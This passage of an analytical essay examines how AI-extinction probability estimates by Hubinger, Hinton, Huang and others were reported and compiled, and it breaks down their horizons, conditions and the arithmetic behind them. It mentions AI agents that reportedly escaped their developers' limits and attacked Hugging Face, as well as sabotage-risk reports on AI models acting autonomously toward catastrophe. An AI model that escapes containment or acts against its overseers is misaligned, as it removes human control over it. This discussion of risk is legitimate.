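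Coxon gave no probability. He was reporting what other people believed, and the word "could" applies to a 1 percent risk as well as a 50 percent risk.

Hubinger gave a number the same night. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces his post in full. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", then added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He thought Anthropic was doing what it could but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

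He also said that "the risk from present models is low", according to a Sky News report that Gaydio republished. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quoted him as worrying instead about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. He thought this was happening faster than expected.

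By September 13, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, compared with 6 million for the researcher Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that Coxon's warning was not new. paddo thinks it drew more attention this time because people who still worked at the companies confirmed it, and Hubinger went furthest by adding a number.

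### A better-specified figure, still without a method

Hubinger's figure is much clearer than Hinton's, Musk's or Amodei's. He wrote it down himself, so there is no need to compare transcripts to learn what he said. It is his probability that AI will kill all humans within ten years, which excludes dictatorships, job losses and even a plague with survivors. He gives the number as his own view ("I personally") and uses "we" only for the belief that AI could kill everyone.

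His figure is also well above the 6 percent in the Automated AI Risk Outlook, where AI models estimated the chance of a milder catastrophe over a longer period, to 2050.

"More than 10 percent" is a lower limit, so Hubinger's statement would be true whether he believed 11 percent or 60. His wording is also ambiguous. Read literally, "it" refers to the statement that AI *could* kill all humans, and the chance that AI will be able to do so is higher than the chance that it will. Almost everyone took him to mean the chance that AI will kill all humans, and he probably did, since a safety researcher who gave only a 10 percent chance of AI becoming that dangerous would be fairly unworried about the risk.

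Hubinger also didn't say how likely he thought superintelligence was within the decade. If nearly all the danger comes from superintelligence, as his remark about present models suggests, the total risk is the chance that it arrives within the decade multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone before the decade ends. Someone who gives superintelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2036 would have to put the second chance above 20 percent to agree with Hubinger, while someone certain it will arrive would only have to put it above 10 percent. They would disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is and how much delaying it would help.

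The low risk from present models also means that the risk can't be the same every year. If it is negligible for the first three years, it must average at least 1.5 percent a year over the other seven, instead of 1.05 percent a year over all ten.

None of the news coverage quotes Hubinger explaining why he chose 10 percent, and the BBC's report, as republished in ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), noted that he did not spell out how AI might wipe people out. He was familiar with more careful work, having been one of two internal reviewers of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) in October 2025. That report concluded that the risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic published the reasoning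 along with an outside review by METR. It covered only models in use in the summer of 2025, so it agrees with what Hubinger said about present models but has no bearing on his 10 percent. Anthropic's safety report of August 2026 is a little more relevant. According to Maxwell, it again rated the risk from AI that does its own research as low, but with less confidence than before, and mentioned "early signs of potential acceleration".

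Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compared the figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave 5 percent for AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked specifically about people losing control of AI. Nolan calls the second number close to Hubinger's but gives no deadline for it. If the respondents were thinking of a century, 10 percent comes to about 0.1 percent a year, a tenth of the rate that Hubinger's figure implies. The two survey answers are also inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different people may have answered the two questions, or the second wording may have made the danger easier to imagine.

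Because of his job, Hubinger should know better than almost anyone how far alignment research has got. But his figure also depends on how fast AI improves, whether governments step in, and whether a hostile AI could kill everyone, and his work gives him less of an advantage on those questions. People who choose a career in preventing AI catastrophes also tend to have already thought such catastrophes likely. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complains that most readers hear the job title and assume they are getting an expert estimate.

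The best evidence in Hubinger's post is therefore his statement, just after the number, that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence. It concerns the present and falls within his own field. Other researchers at the company can confirm or dispute it, and one of them largely confirmed it that same night.

### How "the next decade" became "by 2030"

Hubinger began his post with "Jacob is correct here", which made it easy for readers to treat the two posts as the same claim. Coxon had written about the end of this decade, and Hubinger about the next ten years. The claims are compatible, since there could be some chance that AI kills everyone by 2030 and a greater chance that it does so later, but only Hubinger gave a percentage.

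paddo quotes Hubinger correctly and then, in the article's summary, has him giving over 10 percent "this decade". Shendruk's "by 2030", which more than doubles the yearly risk that Hubinger's figure implies, is the same mistake. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) also has "by 2030" in its headline, but there the date belongs to Coxon's warning and is a fair paraphrase.

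Some reports got the speaker or his employment status wrong. 凤凰网科技 attributed Hubinger's figure to Coxon, whom it called a top AI safety researcher at Anthropic. Coxon had worked on pretraining and had already left the company, so that description fits Hubinger better. Briefly's *Shut It Down* credited the number to a "former Anthropic employee" in its headline and wrote that Hubinger "worked at" the company. He still works there, which is part of what makes the episode striking.

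Maxwell's headline dropped "more than", and the article's opening said the risk applied "without proper safeguards", a condition not in Hubinger's post. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, kept "more than" but left out the ten-year period.

Axios reported the figure in three different ways within a few days. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quoted the posts accurately, but its opening sentence said that three researchers were warning AI could destroy humans "this decade". The article called such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" and also said it would be reckless not to take them seriously, because the people giving them can see unreleased models. Axios' next explainer, on how AI could kill everyone, replaced the number with a "non-zero chance" in the next decade, which almost anyone would accept, including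 people who put the chance at one in a million. The third article gave both the figure and the period correctly.

| Report | Who gave the figure | Horizon | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | Hubinger | Next decade | More than 10% |
| BBC, in ZMINA | Hubinger | Next decade | More than 10% |
| City AM | Hubinger | Next decade | More than 10% |
| CBS News, headline | An Anthropic researcher | None | More than 10% |
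| Maxwell, headline | An Anthropic researcher | Ten years | 10% |
| Axios, first report's opening | Three researchers | This decade | None |
| Axios, explainer's opening | AI researchers | Next decade | "Non-zero" |
| paddo, summary | Anthropic's alignment lead | This decade | More than 10% |
| Shendruk, paraphrase | Hubinger | By 2030 | More than 10% |
| 凤凰网科技 | Coxon | Ten years | More than 10% |
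| Briefly, headline | A former employee | None | More than 10% |

The BBC reported the estimate best. It kept the lower limit, the time period, the word "personally" and the remark about current models, and it told readers what was missing from the post. Nairobi Law Monthly carried an earlier version of the BBC's text with the same qualifications.

Reporters disagreed even about the day Coxon posted. Nolan dated the posts to Monday, and Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* dated them to Sunday. City AM dated them to Wednesday, which is correct in London time.

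In its third article, Axios suggested that a 10 percent p(doom) can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty" inside a lab, while outsiders hear it as they would a warning from Boeing's head of safety. This describes the misunderstanding well, but the uncertainty doesn't make the number less worrying. Suppose a researcher thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 19 percent. The researcher's overall probability of extinction is then 10 percent, and for anyone deciding whether to go ahead, that is as bad as a 10 percent risk they are sure about.

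### Other researchers

Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI systems, posted his own summary of the situation in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He gave no percentage, but he was more specific than Hubinger about the state of the research. He wrote that existing methods can "nudge AIs towards better behavior" but can't reliably align them, and that the plan, insofar as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors. He said companies continue anyway because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers.

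Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, joined Marks in calling Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo. Their agreement supports Coxon's claim about what people at the company believe. It is weaker evidence for the 10 percent figure, because neither man is quoted as endorsing it, and colleagues who discuss the danger every day are likely to share the same mistakes.

paddo also counts Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among those who confirmed the warning. Pachocki did call for "extreme caution", but in a blog post that Nolan dates to the Sunday before Coxon resigned.

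Paul Christiano made his statement on September 9, the day he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and if that happens, "most people could die". "Expect" suggests a probability above 50 percent, but only if superintelligence comes before better alignment, and he gave no probability for that. His claim about deaths also depends on people losing control.

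Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quoted Christiano's "most people could die" without either condition, though it included his view that there was a "meaningful risk" of losing control "in the very near term". "Reaffirm" is too strong for Christiano, because the death of most people isn't extinction and he mentions neither Coxon nor Hubinger in the quoted remarks. It fits Hinton better, the other pioneer in the article, who had called 10 percent a not unreasonable estimate when the BBC asked him about it.

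Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told BBC radio that the posts had shocked her. She thought some of this could be "PR and marketing" before the companies' stock market debuts, but she also asked why anyone would want to say such a thing and said she would plead with investors to stay away. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before any of his equity vested and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. This answers the charge of marketing for Coxon, but not for Hubinger, who stayed. Still, a company preparing to sell shares would take an odd risk by having its head of alignment announce that it had no plan for its most dangerous product.

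The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that he found the replies from Anthropic's staff more shocking than the resignation. He recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away. The engineer was wrong about the timing, which is a reason to be cautious about confident dates from insiders, though Hubinger's ten years leave far more room for error.

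### Anthropic and the politicians

Anthropic's official response to CBS referred to "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to paddo, who calls it boilerplate. Amodei, the company's chief executive, went further on September 12 in an essay where he shared Coxon's concern about self-improving AI, "including at Anthropic", and called for the industry to slow its pace without halting training. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." That weekend he also called the speed of progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*.

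None of the coverage quotes Amodei accepting or rejecting Hubinger's number. Amodei's own estimate of 25 percent doesn't show whether he agrees, because it covers a wider range of disasters and has no deadline.

Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the British prime minister, cited Hubinger's comments within a day. On September 9 he wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, calling for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. He asked Burnham to raise it at the coming G7 and G20 meetings.

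Senator Bernie Sanders used the posts to promote his planned ban on superintelligence. His ally in the House, Greg Casar, called the situation an emergency and demanded hearings, Common Dreams reported. Ted Cruz, a Republican, called Coxon's thread "scary as hell", according to paddo. In their quoted reactions, all three respond to the warning in general, and none mentions the 10 percent.

Jones's letter didn't depend on the number either. He noted that opinions ranged from the end of humanity to "marketing hype", and concluded, "Either way, governments must now step in." A government can want a treaty on superintelligence without knowing whether the risk is 2 percent or 20, though the case for one would be much weaker if the warnings were only hype. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan gave Jones a reason to act at either figure.

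## Jensen Huang's zero percent and Hinton's reply

On September 9, 2026, the day after Hubinger's post, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton about the claim that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," he said, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026). "But nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate." Over the next two weeks, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips for much of the AI industry, put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero. He told another interviewer that Hinton's number had no basis in science. Hinton replied in October that he wasn't predicting anything.

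### Ten percent over a shorter period

Hinton told *Newsnight* that AI wouldn't need a body to do great damage, since it could cause "complete chaos just by talking to people". He also mentioned cyberattacks and, as 凤凰网 reported, deadly viruses. He didn't say how likely any of these was. A few days later he told Australia's ABC radio that listing them missed the point, because the task is to make sure such a system never wants to harm people (Wood (2026), in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). That is sensible advice for researchers, but it means listeners can check only the overall percentage.

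What had changed was his time frame, which had shrunk from as much as 50 years to perhaps ten or less. Whatever he expected to happen in that time, the question put to him was about the next ten years, so on that occasion his 10 percent does have a horizon. The yearly-risk formula shows how much the horizon matters when the total stays at 10 percent:

| Period | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 50 years | 0.21% |
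| 30 years | 0.35% |
| 20 years | 0.53% |
| 10 years | 1.05% |
| 5 years | 2.09% |

Someone who moves the same 10 percent from 50 years to ten has therefore made the danger five times as high per year.

Even if the danger comes almost entirely from the arrival of superintelligence, a shorter period should raise the total risk as well as bring it forward, because researchers would have less time to learn how to control superintelligence. Hinton seems to agree, since 字母榜 reports that he thinks AI is improving itself faster than anyone imagined and that this makes extinction more likely. Yet he still gives the 10 to 20 percent that he gave METR in June 2024. He probably doesn't adjust the number much when his reasons change, which would be unsurprising since he says nobody knows how to estimate it, though something else may have reassured him in the meantime.

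### What Huang's zero covers

CBS released an excerpt of its interview with Huang on September 18 and broadcast the rest two days later. "2030 is not going to be the end of the world," he said, and put the chance at 0 percent (Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). According to TechSpot, when Joe Rogan asked him about Musk's 20 percent in an earlier interview, Huang didn't answer directly but made it clear that he didn't believe in an AI apocalypse.

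The five questions from the start apply to zero percent as well as to 10 percent. The event is "the end of the world", which is narrow if Huang meant it literally, because it excludes a plague that kills a billion people and a permanent dictatorship. The horizon is short, a little over four years if he meant the end of 2030.

Huang attached no condition to his zero percent, but he may have assumed that every company would stop when it should. He told CBS that the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should", and that compromising safety "can't happen". Dina (2026) points out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that shortly before, at the All-In Summit, Huang had said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. A zero chance that depends on companies stopping would be a much weaker claim than a zero chance whatever they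 do, and Huang hasn't said which he meant.

Huang gave no method for his estimate either. He said that safety is mainly an engineering problem and that companies should spend engineering resources on it. This explains how he would reduce the risk, but not why he thinks it is already zero.

Huang's figure, like any forecast of extinction, can be scored only if people survive. If the world is still here in 2031, his Brier score will be 0 and that of someone who said 1 percent will be 0.0001, so the scores will barely distinguish the two forecasts.

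Dina calls zero "a strong number" and notes that the AI companies themselves don't use it. Taken literally, it is stronger than any evidence could justify. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E is:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

If P(H) is exactly zero, the updated probability is also zero, whatever the evidence. Someone who started at zero would have to keep that estimate even while watching AI systems take over the power grid.

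Huang was speaking to a television interviewer, though, and probably meant that the chance was too small to worry about. Read that way, his answer is close to the formal estimates. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.02 percent for extinction by 2030, and even the Automated AI Risk Outlook's 0.47 percent, for a milder catastrophe, rounds to zero percent. These forecasts may be too low.

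A 0.02 percent chance of losing eight billion people is, on average, a loss of 1.6 million. A government that would spend money to prevent a disaster of that size has a reason not to round 0.02 percent down to zero.

### Whether the two men contradict each other

A risk of zero by 2030 and a risk of 10 to 20 percent over several decades can both be right. The risk might be negligible until 2030, because AI isn't yet capable enough, and then rise. Even the ten-year figure that Hinton called not unreasonable is compatible with a negligible risk until 2030, since the yearly risk after that would only have to average about 1.8 percent.

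The figures conflict only if the danger is about the same every year. At 1.05 percent a year, the risk by the end of 2030 would be about 4.4 percent, which is too high to round to zero. Hinton has never said that the danger is constant, and he has no reason to think so, because his argument depends on AI becoming smarter than people.

Huang and Hinton do disagree, but the better evidence is Huang's remark to Axios (2026) in July, which included no number, that the idea of AI being the end of humanity was "complete nonsense". He set no date, so the remark contradicts Hinton over any period.

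Some reports left out the date Huang attached to the CBS figure. 字母榜 says Huang put the chance of AI destroying humanity at zero, and the summary above Hong's article says he gave "a 0% chance" of AI doomsday. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, kept the date, and the CBS News headline, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, has no percentage. Reports of Hinton's numbers had instead added deadlines he didn't give. Both changes made the speaker sound surer about the future than he had been.

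### "Not grounded on science"

On September 23, *The New York Times* published Ezra Klein's podcast interview with Huang. When Klein brought up Hinton's estimate of 10 percent, Huang said it was "not grounded on science" and "not grounded on research". Two reports on this exchange differ about which event the estimate refers to. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) describes it as the chance of "societal collapse", while *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity.

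Hinton doesn't claim that his number is scientific, and he had already conceded most of Huang's point that it isn't. Scribner notes that Hinton told CNN in August that estimates like his were a "wild guess", and he told ABC radio that people were relying on instinct. On ABC, he would commit only to a range from well above 1 percent to well below 99.

Many of Hinton's listeners do make it for him. Huang also told Klein, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." This is his best argument, since reporters repeat the number largely because Hinton has a Nobel Prize. But Huang, who runs a chip company, has offered no research to support his own estimate of zero percent, so it isn't scientific either.

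Huang's second complaint was that all of Hinton's predictions "have been wrong." This is too sweeping. Hinton was badly wrong about how soon AI would outperform doctors at reading medical images, but he was right about neural networks for decades when many of his colleagues doubted them. His extinction estimate can't be counted as wrong yet either, because a 10 percent chance of something happening over the coming decades is consistent with its not having happened by 2026.

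In his reply, Hinton pointed to AI agents that learn to talk to one another and go rogue, which people had dismissed as science fiction a few years earlier. "And it's all happened," he said. He was referring to agents that escaped OpenAI's limits and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The attack shows that AI systems can get out of their developers' control, but it is much weaker evidence about whether those systems could keep control of anything important, or would kill people if they did.

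On the day the interview appeared, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists published a letter calling for an international organization that would write rules for containing AI models with hacking abilities and keep a record of cases in which containment failed. Such a record would partly answer Huang's objection, because researchers could count how often models escape and see whether the rate is rising, which they can't do for extinction.

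Huang also told Klein that the predictions are "hurtful" because they could scare young people away from college if they think AI will take their jobs. In July he had said that scaring workers and companies away from using AI was a greater danger than the ones people warned about. He is not quoted giving evidence of these effects in either interview, though they are plausible. His argument also assumes what it is meant to show, that the risk of extinction is close to zero and frightening students therefore does harm for no benefit. If the risk were 10 percent, a warning that helped would be worth discouraging some students.

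### A bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing

Hinton answered Huang in an interview with Leyland Cecco of the Guardian, published on October 13. He said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. If people were told there was "a 10% possibility of a bus crashing", he said, they wouldn't get on it. In 字母榜's Chinese version, the example is a car that might roll over, and Hinton adds that the number is meant to show that the risk is serious, even though nobody knows how serious.

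The comparison shows why a rough number can be good enough. As with Musk's bet on abundance, whether to go ahead depends on how the possible gain compares with the loss. If a crash is 999 times as bad as the trip is good, getting on is worthwhile only when the chance of a crash is below 0.1 percent. A passenger should refuse whether told 1, 10 or 20 percent, so there is no point in arguing about which figure is right.

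But the threshold is low because a bus ride isn't worth much. People who expect AI to cure diseases and make everyone rich put B far higher. If they think extinction is only nine times as bad as that future is good, their threshold is 10 percent, the bottom of Hinton's range, and their decision depends on whether the risk is 5 percent or 15. A bus passenger can also wait for the next bus or inspect this one, and bus companies know how often their buses crash.

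Hinton's number is still a forecast even if it is called a warning. If the bus had a one in a million chance of crashing, telling people not to board would be bad advice. His warning is correct only if the risk is above some threshold, which is a claim about probability. He made such a claim on *Newsnight*, when he called it silly to say only 1 percent. He can reasonably disown the precision by saying that the risk is well above 1 percent and that even 1 percent would be too much. That would give people the same reason to act without inviting them to quote 10 or 20 percent as a finding.

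Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, ran into the same difficulty with a higher number. In an essay for *TIME* in early October, he put the chance that superintelligent AI kills all humans at roughly 50 percent. He said he wasn't claiming precision. He argued that the most basic disagreements about AI safety won't be settled until it is too late to change course, so people must act without settling them. *Media Monitor* (2026) includes this explanation, but the headline is about the 50 percent figure.

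Hinton described the risk in several ways that autumn, and the headlines suggest how reporters understood him:

| Interview | Hinton's description of the risk | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| *Newsnight*, September | 10% is "not unreasonable" | 凤凰网: a 10% chance of wiping out humanity is not scaremongering |
| ABC radio, September | Well above 1%, well below 99% | Wood: he joins calls to slow AI |
| The Guardian, October | 10 to 20%, but not a prediction | 字母榜: the probability of extinction is 10 to 20% |
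| The Guardian, October | The same | Constantin: "We're creating alien beings" |
| Channel 4 News, November | "A significant chance" | Kennedy: an AI "Chernobyl" is coming |

Headlines tend to include a number even when the speaker has said not to rely on it, and reports can also inflate it. The News International wrote that Hinton had told the BBC "over 10%", a few lines before quoting his actual words. When he gave only a very wide range on ABC radio, Wood's article was about slowing down, and its subheading described experts as guessing at the odds. That came closest to what Hinton says he wants to convey.

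Leaving out the number didn't always make Hinton's view clearer. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, Kennedy (2026) quotes Hinton as saying there is "a significant chance" that AI could exterminate humanity, and that people could still do a lot to prevent it. The title's "is coming" sounds more certain than any percentage he has given. "Significant" could mean 2 percent to one reader and 40 to another, so readers still can't tell how worried he is.

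### The argument from motives

According to Ma (2026), Huang said in May that people who warn of an AI apocalypse were trying to be helpful, though he thought their predictions would backfire. But in September he told CBS that such warnings made no sense to him coming from the people who gave them, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". In the same answer, he said he didn't know what their motives were.

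Huang has suggested several motives for talk of AI risk. In July he told Axios that some companies hoped the government would create "regulations to their advantage". Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI make the same charge, since strict rules can be easier for a large company to meet than for a new competitor. Scribner writes that Huang has also suggested that some of the talk is meant to bring business to the cybersecurity industry. On CBS he said the companies were "not asking for more laws" and wanted "to be relieved of the laws we do have".

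The July and September versions are hard to reconcile, because the companies ask for new rules in one and fewer rules in the other. A company could want both, for example if a mild new rule replaced a stricter old one, but Huang isn't quoted saying so.

The second version has some merit. Six days before the CBS excerpt, Amodei had proposed that leading AI companies agree on safety benchmarks and on limits to how fast they improve their models. According to Wood, he conceded that this would need government support, including waivers from antitrust law, which forbids many agreements among competitors. He was therefore asking for relief from an existing law, and companies that agree to slow down together could also use the agreement to protect their profits. But Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams, which a company that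 only wanted to escape the law would have little reason to offer.

Nvidia has a lot to gain if people believe Huang. Demand for AI chips has made it the most valuable company in the world, and its customers include Anthropic and OpenAI, which would probably buy fewer chips if they slowed down. Axios describes Huang as influential with the Trump administration, which also opposes new AI rules. None of this shows that his estimate of zero percent is wrong, since he would have the same interests even if AI posed no danger.

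What a motive changes is how much a listener can learn from the statement. Suppose that someone in Huang's position would dismiss the danger 95 percent of the time if it were tiny and 80 percent of the time if it were serious. These numbers are invented. A listener who started out undecided should then become only slightly more confident that it is tiny:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54 percent

If a person with nothing at stake would dismiss a tiny danger 90 percent of the time and a serious one only 20 percent of the time, the same words from that person would raise the listener's confidence that the danger is tiny to about 82 percent. The listener would still have to examine any arguments the speaker gave, since their quality doesn't depend on who makes them.

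Hinton has used the argument from motives himself. 字母榜 quotes him as saying that everyone is going by gut feeling, but that these feelings tend to match people's financial interests. This fits Huang well, but it fits Amodei only if frightening people is good for Anthropic's business, as Huang suspects. Because the speaker's interests can explain both a low estimate and a high one, the argument doesn't help anyone choose between them.

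Huang's charge is hard to apply to Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely and has no AI company to promote. Hinton could still be biased in other ways, since he has warned about AI in public for more than three years and would be embarrassed to decide that he had been wrong. But he gains nothing obvious from an antitrust waiver or from regulations that favor one AI company over another. Huang doesn't seem to suspect him of ulterior motives either. In the remarks that reporters quote, he accuses Hinton only of bad predictions and unscientific numbers, and 字母榜 quotes him as saying that he loves Hinton and hates his predictions.

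## Lists that put the figures side by side

Wikipedia, a campaign group's website and news articles carry lists of p(doom) figures that can be used to compare Hinton's estimate with other people's. A list usually gives each person one line, with a number or a range. Most lists leave out the question the person was answering, so two people with the same figure may have been talking about different disasters.

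### Who compiles the lists and what they record

Volunteer editors maintain the table in Wikipedia's *P(doom)* article. In March 2026 the table had 30 entries, each with a percentage, a short description of the person and at least one source. It had no columns for the event, the period or the date. Five entries had explanatory notes, and only Roman Yampolskiy's note gave a period for the disaster.

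By November the table had grown to 39 entries, including one for a live streamer, and editors had added a column of dates. The editors accept newspaper articles, podcasts and posts on X as sources, and the date isn't always the day the person gave the estimate. The table lists Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, at 5 to 50 percent with a date in May 2025, but the source is a question-and-answer post from May 2011. An editor probably entered the day they looked it up, which makes a 14-year-old estimate look recent.

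PauseAI, which campaigns for a temporary halt to training the most powerful AI systems, publishes a *List of p(doom) values* with links from the percentages to their sources. The page warns that people use different definitions and often give no time horizon, "which makes comparing a bit difficult", but still ranks the values from highest to lowest. The ranking includes familiar dangers, such as a gunshot wound to the chest and Russian roulette. The chance of dying in Russian roulette is 1 in 6, or about 17 percent, for one pull of the trigger, and 1 − (5/6)^10, or about 84 percent, for ten pulls if the player spins the cylinder each time. Amodei ranks just above one pull and Musk a little below it, although their usual ranges overlap almost completely. The list gives a period of one year for shark attacks and weekly BASE jumping, but no period for any of the people's estimates.

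An older copy of PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* gave more detail about what some figures meant. It specified that the figure for Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was for AI takeover, and that Hinton's was the "chance of extinction in the next 30 years if unregulated". The May 2026 copy has neither note. The note on Hinton may help explain why reporters gave his December 2024 radio answer a 30-year horizon that his quoted remarks don't contain. The older copy still lists the researcher Jan Leike as working at OpenAI. He left earlier in 2024, so the 30-year figure was probably in circulation before the interview.

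On PauseAI's list, doom includes social collapse after a cyberattack, but elsewhere on its site PauseAI describes the list as showing how likely researchers think human extinction is. Pause IA's French version is titled *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques* ("p(doom) ranking of scientists"), though it includes a co-founder of Twitch and a blogger.

AI Impacts, the group behind the 2023 survey of AI researchers, has a list with more detailed entries. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from advanced AI that plans and acts strategically at more than 10 percent, and another researcher, Nate Soares, put it at 77 percent. Because both estimates cover the same event and deadline, the difference between them is a real disagreement. The list also has two estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord. He gave 10 percent for a catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and 20 percent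 for humanity dying out or losing control of its future if something more intelligent than people is created this century. Wikipedia's table has only the 10 percent estimate.

| List | Event | Horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, March 2026 | One general definition | Yampolskiy only | None |
| PauseAI, older copy | Noted for Hinton and Buterin | Hinton only | Surveys only |
| PauseAI, May 2026 | One general definition | No named person | Surveys only |
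| TechRadar, April 2024 | One general definition | Hinton only | Musk only |
| Axios, September 2026 | Warns that "doom" varies | None | None |
| AI Impacts | Stated for each estimate | Stated for many | Year |

### Where the entries come from

Wikipedia's table had the wrong figure for Yoshua Bengio for a time. In March 2026 it listed 50 percent, citing a 2023 interview with Australia's ABC in which he said, "I got around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic." The table now lists 20 percent. The note beside the entry explains the mistake, because 50 percent was only one of Bengio's inputs, the chance of human-level AI within a decade. Multiplying it by his other input, which was above 50 percent, gives more than 25 percent, so to reach 20 percent he must have allowed at least a 1 in 5 chance that the outcome would still not be catastrophic.

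TechRadar gives Hinton's figure as a 10 percent chance of AI wiping people out within 20 years and writes that Bengio "raises the figure to 20%", as though both had answered the same question. Bengio's reasons are easier to examine in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, where he works through the arguments he had been hearing, partly because he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He later told Turner, in *Humanity faces a 'catastrophic' future if we don’t regulate AI*, that there was "no way to deny the possibility of catastrophic outcomes", a remark that a list of percentages leaves out.

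Yampolskiy gave his highest figure, 99.999999 percent, in a March 2024 post on X that linked to PauseAI's list. Three months later, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy all human civilization. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy asked, "What's the timeframe?" and Fridman chose a hundred years. Business Insider reported Yampolskiy's answer as 99.9 percent, and Axios later gave 99.99.

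These figures are all close to 100 percent, but they imply very different chances of survival. At 99.9 percent, humanity has one chance in 1,000, and at 99.999999 percent, one in 100 million. Wikipedia's note applies the hundred-year period to the whole range, including the figure from the post, which specified no period. The highest figure would then imply at most a one in 100 million chance that nobody builds superintelligence within that time, whether because of a global ban or a nuclear war. Yampolskiy may believe that, or he may have added nines for emphasis.

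The sourcing for Yann LeCun's figure, below 0.01 percent, seems circular. Wikipedia cites TechRadar, which names no interview for it. TechRadar calls LeCun one of the "three godfathers of AI", says he works at Meta and adds that his figure makes doom less likely than an asteroid wiping people out. PauseAI's list has the same description and comparison, and TechRadar refers readers to a list for more estimates, so its writer probably took the entry from PauseAI.

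LeCun's quoted remarks are less exact. TechSpot reported that when *The Wall Street Journal* asked him whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he called the idea "complete B.S." Longterm Wiki's *Yann LeCun* cites a 2024 interview for a p(doom) of "~0%", with "high" confidence. More recently, according to Axios, he has said that any guess is a wild one but doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The asteroid and nuclear comparisons set very different upper limits. One impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs in about 66 million years works out to roughly 0.00015 percent a century. Someone who puts the chance of a nuclear holocaust this century at 5 percent could call AI doom a lot less likely and still mean 1 percent.

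Wikipedia's table listed Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, at 50 percent in March and now lists him at 10 to 90 percent. In the 2022 essay that the table cites, he assumed that very powerful AI would arrive soon and wrote that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover below 10 percent or above 90. The range therefore covers the opinions he found reasonable under that assumption, and the earlier 50 percent was probably just its midpoint.

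### What Sundar Pichai told Lex Fridman

On June 5, 2025, Fridman published an interview with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. Fridman described p(doom) as the probability that AI more capable than people will destroy all of human civilization. He said, "I would say my p(doom) is about 10%," and then asked Pichai for his.

Sundar Pichai didn't give a percentage. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he said that a large organization can achieve almost anything if its people work toward the same goal, but that it is very hard to get all of humanity to do the same. He thought that if p(doom) became high enough, though, everyone would want to lower it, which gave the risk a "self-modulating aspect". This made him optimistic, though he thought "the underlying risk is actually pretty high".

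Pichai was talking about two quantities. Let u be the underlying risk if nobody responds to the danger, and r the share of it that humanity's response removes. The probability of doom is then:

p = u × (1 − r)

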